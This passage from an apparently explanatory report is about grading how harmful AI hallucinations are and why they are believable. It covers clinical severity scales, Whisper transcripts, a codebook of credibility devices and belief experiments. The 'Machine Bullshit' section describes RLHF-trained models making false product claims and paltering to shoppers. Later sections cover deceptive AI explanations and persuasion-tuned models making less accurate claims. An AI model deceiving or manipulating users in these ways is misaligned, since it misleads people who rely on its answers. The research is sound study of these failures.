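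The consequence levels are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. They depend on how bad the injury is and how many patients it affects. A minor injury to one patient, who should soon recover, is "minor", and the death of one patient is "major". Harm to several patients always ranks one level above the same harm to one patient, so several deaths are "catastrophic".

The likelihood levels run from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, to "very high", for errors in more than 90%. Suppose one note in a set of 25 wrongly says that a patient has no drug allergies. The consequence is "major", because the wrong drug could kill the patient. The likelihood is "low", because one note in 25 is 4%. A set of 25 notes is too small to measure a "very low" likelihood, because an error that appears even once is already above 1%.

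The word "major" has two meanings in this scheme. On the two-level scale it means that the error could change the patient's care, and on the five-level scale it means death, permanent incapacity or something comparable. An error that sends a patient for an unnecessary blood test could be major on the first and minor on the second. The 44% figure comes from the two-level scale, so quoting it without naming the scale could mislead readers.

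Likelihood also describes the system rather than a particular falsehood. It helps a hospital decide whether to use the software, but a grader looking at a false sentence already knows that the error has occurred. The grader might instead want to know how likely the error is to cause harm, for instance by leading somebody to prescribe the drug. The percentages don't measure this, only how often the error appears in the notes.

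Two of the seven authors scored the consequences. They were not independent, because all seven worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product the experiments were meant to improve.

### Does a larger invention do more harm?

The lawyer's case shows that harm does not always rise with the extent of fabrication, so a scale for one can't reliably measure the other. The two may still tend to rise together, and a small Japanese study seems to support this.

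Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, checked 11 machine-written summaries at a hospital in Kyoto. They used Asgari and colleagues' four types and two-level scale, and called an error major if it could cause problems in managing the patient.

| Type | Hallucinations | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6 | 5 |
| Contextual | 12 | 5 |
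| Causality | 1 | 0 |
| Negation | 0 | 0 |

The fabrications were illnesses the patient did not have and diagnoses the model had inferred from symptoms. The contextual errors were typically old measurements presented as current ones, which would count as wrong details on the six-grade order. The fabrications were therefore the larger inventions, and 83% of them were major, compared with 42% of the contextual errors.

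Nineteen errors are too few to establish this as a general rule. If the ten major grades had been assigned at random among the 18 fabrications and contextual errors, at least five of the six fabrications would have been graded major about 12% of the time. Regrading one major fabrication as minor would cut the 83% to 67%. The errors also came from few patients, and eight of the 19 were in two summaries. The two authors assigned both the error types and the severity grades, so their view of what counts as a fabrication could have influenced their view of its harm.

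Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 visits. They classed an error as an "inaccuracy" if the original note contained the correct information and as a "hallucination" if it did not. One emergency physician then scored every error for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations only 0.42. Many of the hallucinations were harmless. In 15 of 48 cases, the model had filled in a gap where the hospital had blacked out part of the notes to protect patients' identities. Other hallucinations were standard advice, such as when to return to the hospital, and were often appropriate for the patient even though the doctor had not written them down.

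This evidence is no stronger than the Japanese result. There were only ten inaccuracies, and their scores varied so much that the gap could easily be chance. The worst error in the study was a hallucination, which is not apparent from the averages. The model wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The physician gave this error a 6, nearly a third of all the points given to the 48 hallucinations. Without it, their average would fall to about 0.30.

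Negations are the clearest case of a small change that can do great harm. "Allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, and on the six-grade order the mistake is only a wrong detail. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most concerning of their four types. Most were in the treatment plan section of the note, and they contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. A colleague who reads the note but did not hear the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. In one summary studied by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 reported a negative result as positive on an eye-movement test that helps doctors recognise strokes in dizzy patients.

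*CuraView* (2026), a system for finding errors in hospital discharge summaries, uses grades meant to reflect both an error's potential harm and how easily the patient's record exposes it. It gives its most critical grade to statements that contradict the record, including reversed negations, and places wholly invented events one grade lower. Contradictions get the top grade partly because they are easy to prove. An invented cancer diagnosis would therefore rank below a wrong blood pressure reading if the record contained the correct reading and never mentioned cancer.

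### Whisper's invented sentences

Outside medicine, the best-known figures on harmful hallucinations concern Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) considers the harm that could follow when a judge, an employer or an insurer reads a false transcript, usually harm to the speaker.

Researchers used 13,140 short recordings of interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than the real speech, then checked these by hand. This method misses any invented text that was the same in both runs.

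Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4% of all recordings. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The paper mistakenly describes the 1.4% as a share of transcripts. The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, about 1.2% of all transcripts.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful, in three categories that sometimes overlapped:

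| Kind of harm | What it covers | Share of the 312 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence | Violence or death, sexual innuendo, stereotypes | 19% |
| Inaccurate associations | Made-up names, places, relationships or health conditions | 13% |
| False authority | Phrases typical of online videos or newscasts, thanks to viewers, website links | 8% |

In one recording, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people". That sentence could do real damage in a court transcript. Whisper ended its transcript of a Cinderella retelling with "Thank you for watching!", which falls under false authority. Such phrases could help fraudsters or mislead children, but it is hard to see what harm this one would do. The 38% is best read as the share of transcripts with a kind of content that could be harmful somewhere. It does not show how many would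 have harmed anyone in the setting where the words were spoken.

When the researchers tried the 187 recordings again in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Much higher rates have been reported since, but for recordings with no speech. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) played a later version of the model 8,732 clips of city noise, and it wrote something for 99.97% of them. The transcript was the single word "so" for 55% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the inventions ran to more than five tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. A model can therefore invent text for nearly every recording and still do very little harm.

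Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, tested the same version on the same collection with Whisper's built-in silence filter on. The rate was 76%, and on another set of everyday sounds it was 44%. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, found one invented sentence in 4 of 16 transcripts of longer recordings. That is 25% of transcripts, but the rate would be far lower if they had counted sentences.

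None of these later studies graded harm. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of errors from several speech-to-text models, grades severity, but by how far an error changes the meaning. There is therefore no later figure directly comparable to the 38%.

### What the top of the scale means

Every harm scale needs an anchor, a description of what each level means in the world. Clinical researchers can borrow one from the World Health Organization (WHO), which has five classes of harm to patients:

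- None: no symptoms and no treatment needed.
- Mild: symptoms with little or brief loss of function, needing at most observation or minor treatment.
- Moderate: more than minimal treatment, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm.
- Severe: life-saving or other major treatment, a shorter life expectancy, or major lasting harm.
- Death: the incident probably caused the death or brought it forward.

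Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used these classes to study bad advice. They wrote 259 next steps that an inexperienced doctor might wrongly suggest, had clinicians grade the harm of each, and tested whether models would repeat them. On average, the models repeated 58% of the mild suggestions and 32% of those that could cause death. A single overall rate would have hidden both this difference and how often the models still repeated potentially fatal advice.

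The kind of harm used to grade errors depends on the field. Schmidtová and colleagues grade errors in hotel descriptions by how much they could harm the business. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) examines how safe advice is for different users, and covers money, housing and work as well as health. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) ranks errors about medical images by their effect on diagnosis and treatment.

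| Setting | Levels | Top level | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO classes | 5 | Death | Patient |
| Emergency summaries | 8 | Potential for death | Patient |
| Hotel descriptions | 3, plus "no error" | Demand for compensation or real risk to reputation | Company |
| Everyday advice | 7 | Death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin | User |
| Medical images | 5 | Catastrophic error | Patient |

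The medical image tiers are less uniform than they appear in the table. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review by Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), lists them as catastrophic, serious, moderate, minor-significant and minor. But the original scheme has a tier for "prompt-induced" hallucinations, which is defined by the cause of the error rather than its effect. These hallucinations occur when the question is confused or has a false premise. A false premise about which scanner took an image may do no harm, while one about a tumour could lead to an operation.

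### Choices to make before grading

More levels allow finer distinctions, but only if graders can tell them apart. On the scale that Williams and colleagues used, levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury. Some levels may also be unnecessary. Nakano and Imura dropped the five-level scale because errors in rehabilitation summaries were unlikely to kill or permanently disable anyone. It is sensible to have one level for each available response. If an editor can only block a text, correct it or let it through, three levels are enough. How to convert the levels into numerical weights is a separate decision.

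The grader must also decide whether to grade potential or actual harm. The WHO classes describe incidents that have already happened, so Lopez and colleagues had to apply them to events that had not happened. Most studies of generated text grade potential harm because nobody has followed the reader to see what happened. In Kyoto, therapists corrected every draft before it became final, so the ten major errors may not have affected any patient. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire about how reliable users find a model, notes that harm depends on what the reader does with a falsehood. A measure of actual harm would therefore depend as much on the people checking the text as on the text.

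Grading by potential harm needs a limit, since almost any error could hurt someone if the circumstances were unlikely enough. *PReMind* (2026), a test of the advice that models give in hazardous situations, sets a strict one. Advice is "critical" only if it makes death or serious injury likely in the situation described, or prevents an urgent life-saving action. A hedge lowers the grade only if it makes the action depend on the danger being absent. For an electrical fire, "perhaps use water on the fire" would stay critical, while "use water if the power is off" might not.

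A falsehood's grade can change greatly depending on whose harm is counted. Suppose a hotel description invents a lift, and a guest in a wheelchair arrives to find only stairs. If the guest goes elsewhere without complaining, the company loses little, and a scale based on business impact would rate the error as minor. The person harmed may also be someone other than the reader. If a summary credits the mayor's opinion to the head librarian, the librarian could lose her job even if the reader is unaffected. Comparing different kinds of harm is also difficult. *Safe for Whom?* puts complete financial ruin on the same level as death, which not every grader would accept.

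Finally, a grade can apply to a type of error or to each instance. Grading by type takes less work, because the annotator only has to recognise the type. Koenecke and colleagues graded this way with their harm categories, and *RxScribe Bench* does so with invented medicines. The clinical results suggest that type is a poor substitute for reading each error. In the Kyoto study, five of the contextual errors were major and seven were minor. In the emergency department study, the most common type of hallucination was filling in a blacked-out passage. The model did this with the false stroke diagnosis in one summary and with the word "headache" in another.

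## Identifying what makes a fabrication believable

A falsehood is more likely to do harm if readers believe it. Annotators can record what might persuade readers by marking the credibility devices in a text, such as an exact figure or a named witness.

### Three ways to judge a statement

Lucassen and Schraagen (2011), in *Factual accuracy and trust in information*, proposed a model of how people decide whether to trust what they read. Lucassen (2013) developed it in a dissertation, *Trust in online information*, with Wikipedia as the test case. Readers have three routes:

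- Content: they compare the statement with what they already know, which requires knowledge of the subject.
- Surface features: they look at how the text presents the information. This takes no knowledge of the subject, but readers have to know which features usually go with reliable information.
- Source: they consider where the information comes from, which requires earlier experience of that source.

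*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) counts length, references, pictures and writing style among surface features. People who know a topic mostly check the facts, while newcomers pay more attention to these features.

Anyone who attended the Elm Street meeting can tell from the content that the weeping teacher is made up. Most readers were not there, so they have to rely on surface features and source, and a language model can make both look right.

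A falsehood can also pass the content test without any device. The claim in output (b) that the council closed the library to save money is plausible because most readers know that councils do this. That plausibility comes from the claim itself, so it is not covered by a codebook of devices.

### A codebook of nine devices

The examples below come from the library outputs or are variations on them.

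| Device | Definition | Sign to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise number | An exact amount, date or time | Figures, or numbers written as words | "to save £140,000 a year" |
| Named person | An individual identified by name | A proper name, often with a title | "Councillor Denise Pruitt" |
| Direct quotation | Words presented as exactly what somebody said or wrote | Quotation marks | "We kept it open for as long as we could" |
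| Cited source | A document, study or organisation given as the origin of a claim | "According to", a title, a link | "according to a council report" |
| Claimed expertise or experience | A job, training or personal history that seems to qualify somebody to speak | A profession, years of practice, "I was there" | "She had taken her pupils to the library every Friday for thirty years" |
| Narrative and sensory detail | Actions in sequence, or things a witness could see, hear or feel | "Then", "halfway through"; tears, noise, weather | "Halfway through she began to weep" |
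| Confident tone | Wording that adds certainty to a claim | "Clearly", "certainly", "there is no doubt" | "The council clearly acted to save money" |
| Modest hedge | An admission of doubt that leaves the invented claim standing | "Not yet known", "more research is needed" | "The exact savings are not yet known" |
| Vague reference | People, amounts or times described too loosely to identify | "Experts", "many residents", "in recent months" | "Many residents said the council needed the money" |

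Named people, cited sources and claims of expertise could make a fabrication believable through the source route, where the reader judges the councillor, the report or the teacher instead of the summary. Someone who has never heard of Denise Pruitt may trust her because of the title "Councillor". Vague references to "experts" or "residents" could work the same way if the reader trusts those groups.

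Surface features such as numbers, quotations and tone could make a fabrication believable. In careful writing, an exact figure usually means that somebody counted, and quotation marks mean that somebody recorded the words. Readers may expect the same of generated text, even though a fabricated figure or quotation has no such count or record behind it. A confident tone can suggest that the writer knows the answer, and a modest hedge can suggest that the writer has checked and is admitting the gaps.

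The content of narrative detail could make a fabrication more believable. Many readers have seen people upset at losing a local service, so the teacher's tears fit what they know, even though they know nothing about this meeting. Only experiments can show how much any of the nine devices raises belief.

### Rules for difficult cases

One phrase can contain several devices. "Dr Ann Lyle, who has studied library closures for 22 years" has a name, a claim of expertise and a precise number, and the annotator should mark all three. If the rules allowed only one label, annotators would have to choose arbitrarily, as they did with Hasan Cetin, the invented rescuer with an invented quotation.

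The annotator should label a statement confident only if it contains a word that adds certainty. A plain statement such as "The council acted to save money" does not count, because most sentences have no hedge and a label that fits most sentences is useless.

Hedges need the most care because some of them warn the reader. The hedge in "possibly to save money" applies to the invented motive itself. In "The exact savings are not yet known", the hedge covers only the amount and still presupposes that there are savings. Only the second is a modest hedge, so annotators should note which claim each hedge covers. They should include both kinds in the record of devices, but not in the severity grade.

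A modest hedge can mislead readers because admitting doubt is normally a sign of credibility. Hypothesis' *How Annotation Enables Machine Learning* describes annotators highlighting passages where news stories acknowledge uncertainty, which counts in a story's favour on a draft list of credibility indicators.

Accurate text also contains the features that make fabrications believable. A citation of an invented council report can look identical to a citation of a real one, though only the real report is evidence. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) divides credibility indicators for news articles into content signals, which an annotator can judge from the text alone, and context signals, which require outside sources or information about the article. Graders can apply the same distinction by first marking every citation and then searching for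 the cited report. They should also mark accurate sentences, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the false ones contain more of these features.

### Detail that nobody can check

Specific detail and vagueness can both make a fabrication believable, because they suit different readers. This explains an apparent conflict in the codebook. Names and numbers can be checked, but they are vivid and may persuade a reader who never checks them. A vague phrase such as "many residents" is dull, but it is almost impossible to refute, even for a reader who does check.

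Some details are both vivid and hard to check. The weeping teacher has no name, and output (d) cites no document.

| Phrase | Specific? | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Councillor Denise Pruitt" | Yes | The list of council members |
| "£140,000 a year" | Yes | The council's budget |
| "Halfway through she began to weep" | Yes | Only by asking people who were at the meeting |
| "Many residents" | No | Hardly at all, since almost any number could count as many |

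Annotators should therefore record, for each device, whether a reader could check it and how. Counting details alone would group the invented councillor with the invented tears, although a reader can find out in a minute that the councillor doesn't exist.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted vague references in text from two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. Each model wrote 18 to 20 neutral texts and 27 to 34 texts in response to requests for misinformation on each of five topics. A program searched the texts for a fixed list of phrases, such as "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months". The requested misinformation contained between 0.90 and 1.68 of these phrases per paragraph, depending on the model and topic, while the neutral texts contained none.

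We should treat that zero with some caution, because accurate local news is full of phrases like "local officials". Their complete absence suggests that the neutral texts may have been a different kind of writing. A fixed list also misses any vague phrase not on it, and it counts "many residents" even if the next sentence gives the exact number.

The count also doesn't show that vague text is false. Kanaan and colleagues had two annotators audit 150 texts from a separate, larger collection of requested misinformation. The annotators judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. Because a request for misinformation doesn't always produce a falsehood, the vague phrases are a sign that misinformation was requested but can't establish whether the text is false.

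The two annotators often disagreed. Their kappa was only 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. All their disagreements were about whether a text was true or unverifiable. Vague wording may be part of the reason, since it is hard to say whether "many residents are worried" is true or impossible to check.

### AI-written and human-written misinformation

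An older study found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, added detail instead. In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had it write a news version and an informal post for each of 250 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation that they assumed people had written. GPT-3 added details such as full names, affiliations and supporting evidence in 67.8% of the 500 texts, and expressed uncertainty or admitted a limitation in 13.2%.

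In one case, the original post cited unnamed "doctors" for the claim that inhaling steam could eradicate the virus. GPT-3's version cited a named infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University and quoted remarks the specialist had supposedly made to Fox News. The false claim stayed much the same, but GPT-3 replaced the vague reference with a named expert, a cited source and a direct quotation.

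Zhou and colleagues then compared 120 pairs of texts using a checklist based on advice from two veteran journalists on how to judge the news. These are the shares of texts with each feature:

| Feature | Human-written | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Background that makes a source look credible | 14.2% | 28.3% |
| Statistics | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| Statement or finding from an authority | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Personal story, observation or opinion | 10.8% | 17.5% |
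| Confident wording | 10.8% | 31.7% |
| Alternatives or uncertainty acknowledged | 0.8% | 19.2% |

Confidence and hedging both increased, so an annotator should not treat them as opposite ends of one scale. A text can use confident wording about whether a cure works and cautious wording about how many people have tried it. One GPT-3 text about a drug included the words "more research is needed to confirm the findings", which implies that there were findings.

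The differences depended on the type of text. GPT-3's news stories cited an authority in 31.7% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the paired human-written texts, but its posts did so only slightly more often than the human ones (20.0% and 18.3%). Confident wording increased most in the posts, from 11.7% in the human texts to 41.7% in GPT-3's. A comparison of two models therefore needs texts of the same type.

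The comparison also has weaknesses. GPT-3 sometimes turned one sentence into a paragraph, which left more room for devices. The percentages count whole texts, and a rate per hundred words would be fairer. GPT-3 also worked from a summary of each false story, which mentioned the kind of evidence in the original, if there was any. A model that makes a mistake while summarising a council meeting may use quite different devices.

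The findings of *Synthetic Lies* and *Beyond Belief* are compatible. *Synthetic Lies* compares a model's misinformation with people's, while *Beyond Belief* compares it with neutral text from the same model. The phrase list in *Beyond Belief* could not detect added names or statistics, and the checklist in *Synthetic Lies* had no entry for vague references. However, "experts" was among the words most typical of GPT-3's posts, so a model can use both vague references and added details such as names or statistics.

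The definition of confident language also affects the results. When software counted words that express certainty, GPT-3's texts had 10% more of them than the human-written texts, which was not a significant difference. The annotators found confident wording about three times as often, but their definition included words of necessity, such as "should" and "must". Anyone who counts confident language should publish the words or examples that qualify.

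Wilczyński and colleagues ran a similar word count on quiz hints from five older models. Words of certainty and self-reference appeared only in the hints meant to mislead, but the comparison included only 20 truthful hints. A psychologist also judged how the misleading hints persuaded, and found that 82.5% relied on reasoning that looked logical and none relied on the speaker's credibility. None of the nine devices covers bad reasoning that looks sound, so a grader who studies explanations or advice may need to add a tenth.

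### What training on human approval does

A model can use these devices without any plan to deceive. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, notes that models can pick up persuasive styles from their training text. Developers can also reward a model, directly or by accident, for answers that persuade people.

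Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what happens when training rewards answers that please users. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They divide it into four main categories:

| Category | What it covers | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive language with no real content | "The vote was a defining moment for the whole community." |
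| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | "On 4 March three councillors voted against closing the Elm Street library." |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities | "Some say the closure may have been about money." |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | "The council closed the library to save money." |

These categories don't match the codebook exactly. Weasel words include both hedges and vague references. An unverified claim may itself be a hallucination, while paltering doesn't have to contain anything false or invented. Adding up the four categories would therefore mix what a text claims with how it is worded.

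A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, assigned the labels from written descriptions of the categories. To check the labels, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people and had ten judge each of 30 answers for each category. The people barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

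The model agreed better with the majority of each group of ten. Its kappa was 0.80 for unverified claims, about 0.4 for empty rhetoric and paltering, and 0.21 for weasel words. It matched the majority on 83.3% of the weasel word judgements, but one label was so common there that many matches could have occurred by chance. The majority is also a weak standard when group members disagree so much. In a second study, 300 people saw the model's reasoning before they judged its labels, and between 89% and 96% agreed with them. Reading the reasoning probably influenced them, as the paper acknowledges.

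By contrast, the two annotators in *Synthetic Lies* reached a kappa of 0.96 on a trial set of 15 pairs, after discussing their disagreements on an earlier set. The categories don't explain the whole gap, because these annotators were researchers who had practised together, while the 1,200 people had only read short definitions. Still, annotators probably agree more easily on whether a text cites a study than on whether it is evasive, which is a reason to build a codebook from features they can point to.

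In the training experiment, Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. In simulated shopping conversations, the model could see product details that the customer could not. When the details did not say whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the details ruled the feature out, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

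One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before the training, the model recommended the cheapest one that had the filter. Afterwards, it recommended a cheaper machine that "may meet your requirement" and called it popular with customers, although the product details did not specify the filter or mention popularity. The paper classifies this answer as paltering, but under the codebook it would also count as a hedge and a vague reference.

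All four categories became more common in the shopping test. Paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller in two other tests, roughly 8% to 10% for assistants giving advice or selling products and 4% to 10% for political questions. The training clearly changed these two models, but the size of the effect in one setting does not reliably predict its size in another.

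The paper also has a Bullshit Index, which measures how far a model's claims depend on what it seems to treat as true:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether the model asserts it. An index near 1 means the two are unrelated, while an index near 0 means they are closely linked, either because the model is sincere or because it systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes. The index rose by 0.285 after the training. The paper's figures for GPT-4o-mini do not fit the formula, because a correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52, but the paper reports 0.952. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, since −0.048 gives 0.952. The index describes a model's behaviour over many statements, so it cannot show which of two falsehoods is easier to believe.

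Liang and colleagues also estimated how each category affected the quality of the shoppers' decisions. Paltering was linked to a loss of 0.49 points on the paper's scale of benefit to the shopper before the training and 0.89 points afterwards, when it was the largest loss of any category. Weasel words were linked to a loss of 0.15 points before the training but had no significant effect afterwards, even though they had become more common. These estimates depend on o3-mini's labels, which were weakest for weasel words, but they suggest that the number of evasive phrases in an answer is a poor measure of its harm.

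## Measuring how far these features raise belief

To measure how far a feature of the wording raises belief, an experiment has to change only that feature and keep the false claim fixed. Any difference in belief then comes from that feature.

### An experiment with the Elm Street library

Take the claim in output (b) that the council closed the library to save money. The experiment needs a claim that is false, not merely unsupported, so suppose the council's minutes give an unsafe roof as the only reason. Each participant reads one of these versions:

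| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | The council closed the library to save money. |
| Filler | The council, which met on 4 March, closed the library to save money. |
| Precise number | The council closed the library to save £140,000 a year. |
| Cited source | According to a council report, the council closed the library to save money. |
| Confident tone | The council clearly closed the library to save money. |
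| Anecdote | The council closed the library to save money. A retired teacher wept when she heard there was none left to run it. |

The filler version controls for length, because most devices make a text longer and length alone may make it more persuasive. The anecdote would need its own, longer filler version.

Participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the council closed the library to save money, once before reading and once after. If belief rises by 8 points after the plain version and 13 points after the version with a cited source, the citation added 5 points. Without the plain version, an experimenter might attribute all 13 points to the citation.

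The experiment needs dozens of claims, because a result from only one might reflect people's trust in council reports rather than the effect of citations in general. Each claim should appear with every device, with different participants seeing each version. Otherwise a device that happened to accompany plausible claims would look persuasive.

Some of the claims must also be true. These made-up ratings show why:

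| Wording | Average belief in false claims | Average belief in true claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Cited source | 58 | 68 | 10 |
| Modest hedge | 42 | 52 | 10 |
| Absurd detail | 42 | 60 | 18 |

The hedge made people doubt true and false claims alike, while the absurd detail helped them tell false claims from true ones. Psychologists call this ability *discernment*, and a simple measure of it is average belief in true claims minus average belief in false ones. If the experiment had used only false claims, the hedge and the absurd detail would have seemed to protect people equally well.

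Published experiments meet only some of these conditions.

### Detail and confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and the confidence of AI responses separately. Their 304 American participants each judged 12 factual statements and 12 opinions, before and after reading a response written by a language model. There were two levels of detail and three of confidence:

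| Feature | Level | What the response contained |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Low | One citation, one key fact and at most one statistic |
| Detail | High | At least two of each |
| Confidence | Low | A hedge, such as "I'm not sure" |
| Confidence | Medium | Neither hedges nor assertive words |
| Confidence | High | Assertive words, such as "undoubtedly" |

"Medium confidence" therefore means plain wording, like the plain version in the library experiment.

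Participants gave their beliefs on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest at 50. Subtracting 50 gives a belief x whose sign shows which side the person is on. With x_i for the belief before the response and x_p for the belief after it, the two measures are:

- Belief switch: x_i and x_p have opposite signs, so the person has changed sides.
- Belief shift: a × (x_p − x_i), where a is 1 if the response supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it.

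If the response supports a statement, someone who moves from 40 to 70 has switched sides, with a shift of 30. Someone who moves from 70 to 90 has a shift of 20 but hasn't switched, so a study that recorded only changes of side would miss that shift.

Plain wording moved people most:

| Confidence | Average belief shift | Average self-rated influence of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (hedged) | 10.6 | 56.7 |
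| Medium (plain) | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| High (assertive) | 13.2 | 61.9 |

High detail added an estimated 3.7 points to the belief shift. The paper reports the same average, 11.6, for both levels of detail, which must be a mistake. The averages for the other conditions imply an overall average of about 13.1, so if 11.6 belongs to the low-detail responses, the high-detail ones averaged about 14.7.

The results for switching were similar. High detail multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4, and plain wording by about 2.1 compared with hedged wording. Assertive wording had no clear effect. Strictly, the estimate for detail applies to hedged responses and the estimates for confidence apply to low-detail ones, because the statistical model uses hedged, low-detail responses as its baseline. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two features. Detailed, plainly worded responses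 moved belief most because each feature helped separately.

These results suggest that annotators should not treat a confident tone as more persuasive than a plain one. Assertive responses moved people slightly less than plain ones, although the study compared each only with hedged responses, not with each other. The hedges applied to the answer itself, so the study shows that a real warning lowers belief but does not show the effect of a modest hedge.

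The detail condition combines citations, facts and statistics, which the codebook counts as at least two devices, so the extra 3.7 points cannot be attributed to any one of them.

A larger problem for grading fabrications is that the AI's answers in the fact-checking task were always correct, though participants did not know this. The opinion questions had no right answer. The results therefore show how wording affects people's acceptance of correct answers. The same wording may well make false answers more believable too, but the experiment did not test this.

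Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials. Their belief moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of trials, and away from the position they thought it had taken in 12.2%. A library experiment should therefore ask participants what the summary claimed. Shifts were also larger among people whose initial beliefs were weak, and most readers of a summary about an unfamiliar council would start with weak beliefs.

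### Explanations for a false verdict

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did test falsehoods. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. One group saw only the verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

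This is close to the library design, because only the support for the false verdict changes. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation for calling it true described a nationwide bus tour, named the campaign behind it and listed Raleigh as a stop.

| | Effect on belief in false headlines | Effect on belief in true headlines |
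|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Adding explanations increased the effect of the bare verdict by a little under half. The explanations made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less, so they reduced discernment rather than simply making people more trusting. But most of the effect still came from the bare verdict, and people's beliefs shifted a lot when an AI system told them something was true without giving a reason.

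A deceptive explanation raised belief in a false headline by 0.35 points less if the verdict did not follow logically from it. (In one sentence, the paper describes such explanations as increasing belief, but the negative coefficient and the section's heading show the opposite.) The lower effect supports adding sound-looking reasoning to the codebook as a tenth device. When given a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more than others did.

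Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They had not included this comparison in their pre-registered plan, the list of analyses they published before collecting data. The difference may simply arise because someone who already leans towards the right answer has less room to move further towards it than to move away from it.

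The explanations differ from the bare verdicts in length, facts, names and reasoning, so the 0.32 points measure the combined effect of these differences. The researchers also used only 28 headlines and selected the best of several explanations for each. The trivia results need even more caution. One item, "The black box in a plane is black", is marked as true, while its "deceptive" explanation correctly states that black boxes are painted bright orange.

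### More claims, but fewer accurate ones

If detail raises belief, a model used to persuade people should supply a lot of it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, a model used a randomly chosen strategy to try to persuade a participant of a position. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

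Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points out of 100. Models told to present many facts and a lot of evidence moved it by 10.60 points, the largest shift of any strategy. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

The instruction asked for high-quality facts, but accuracy fell in the most persuasive models:

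| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

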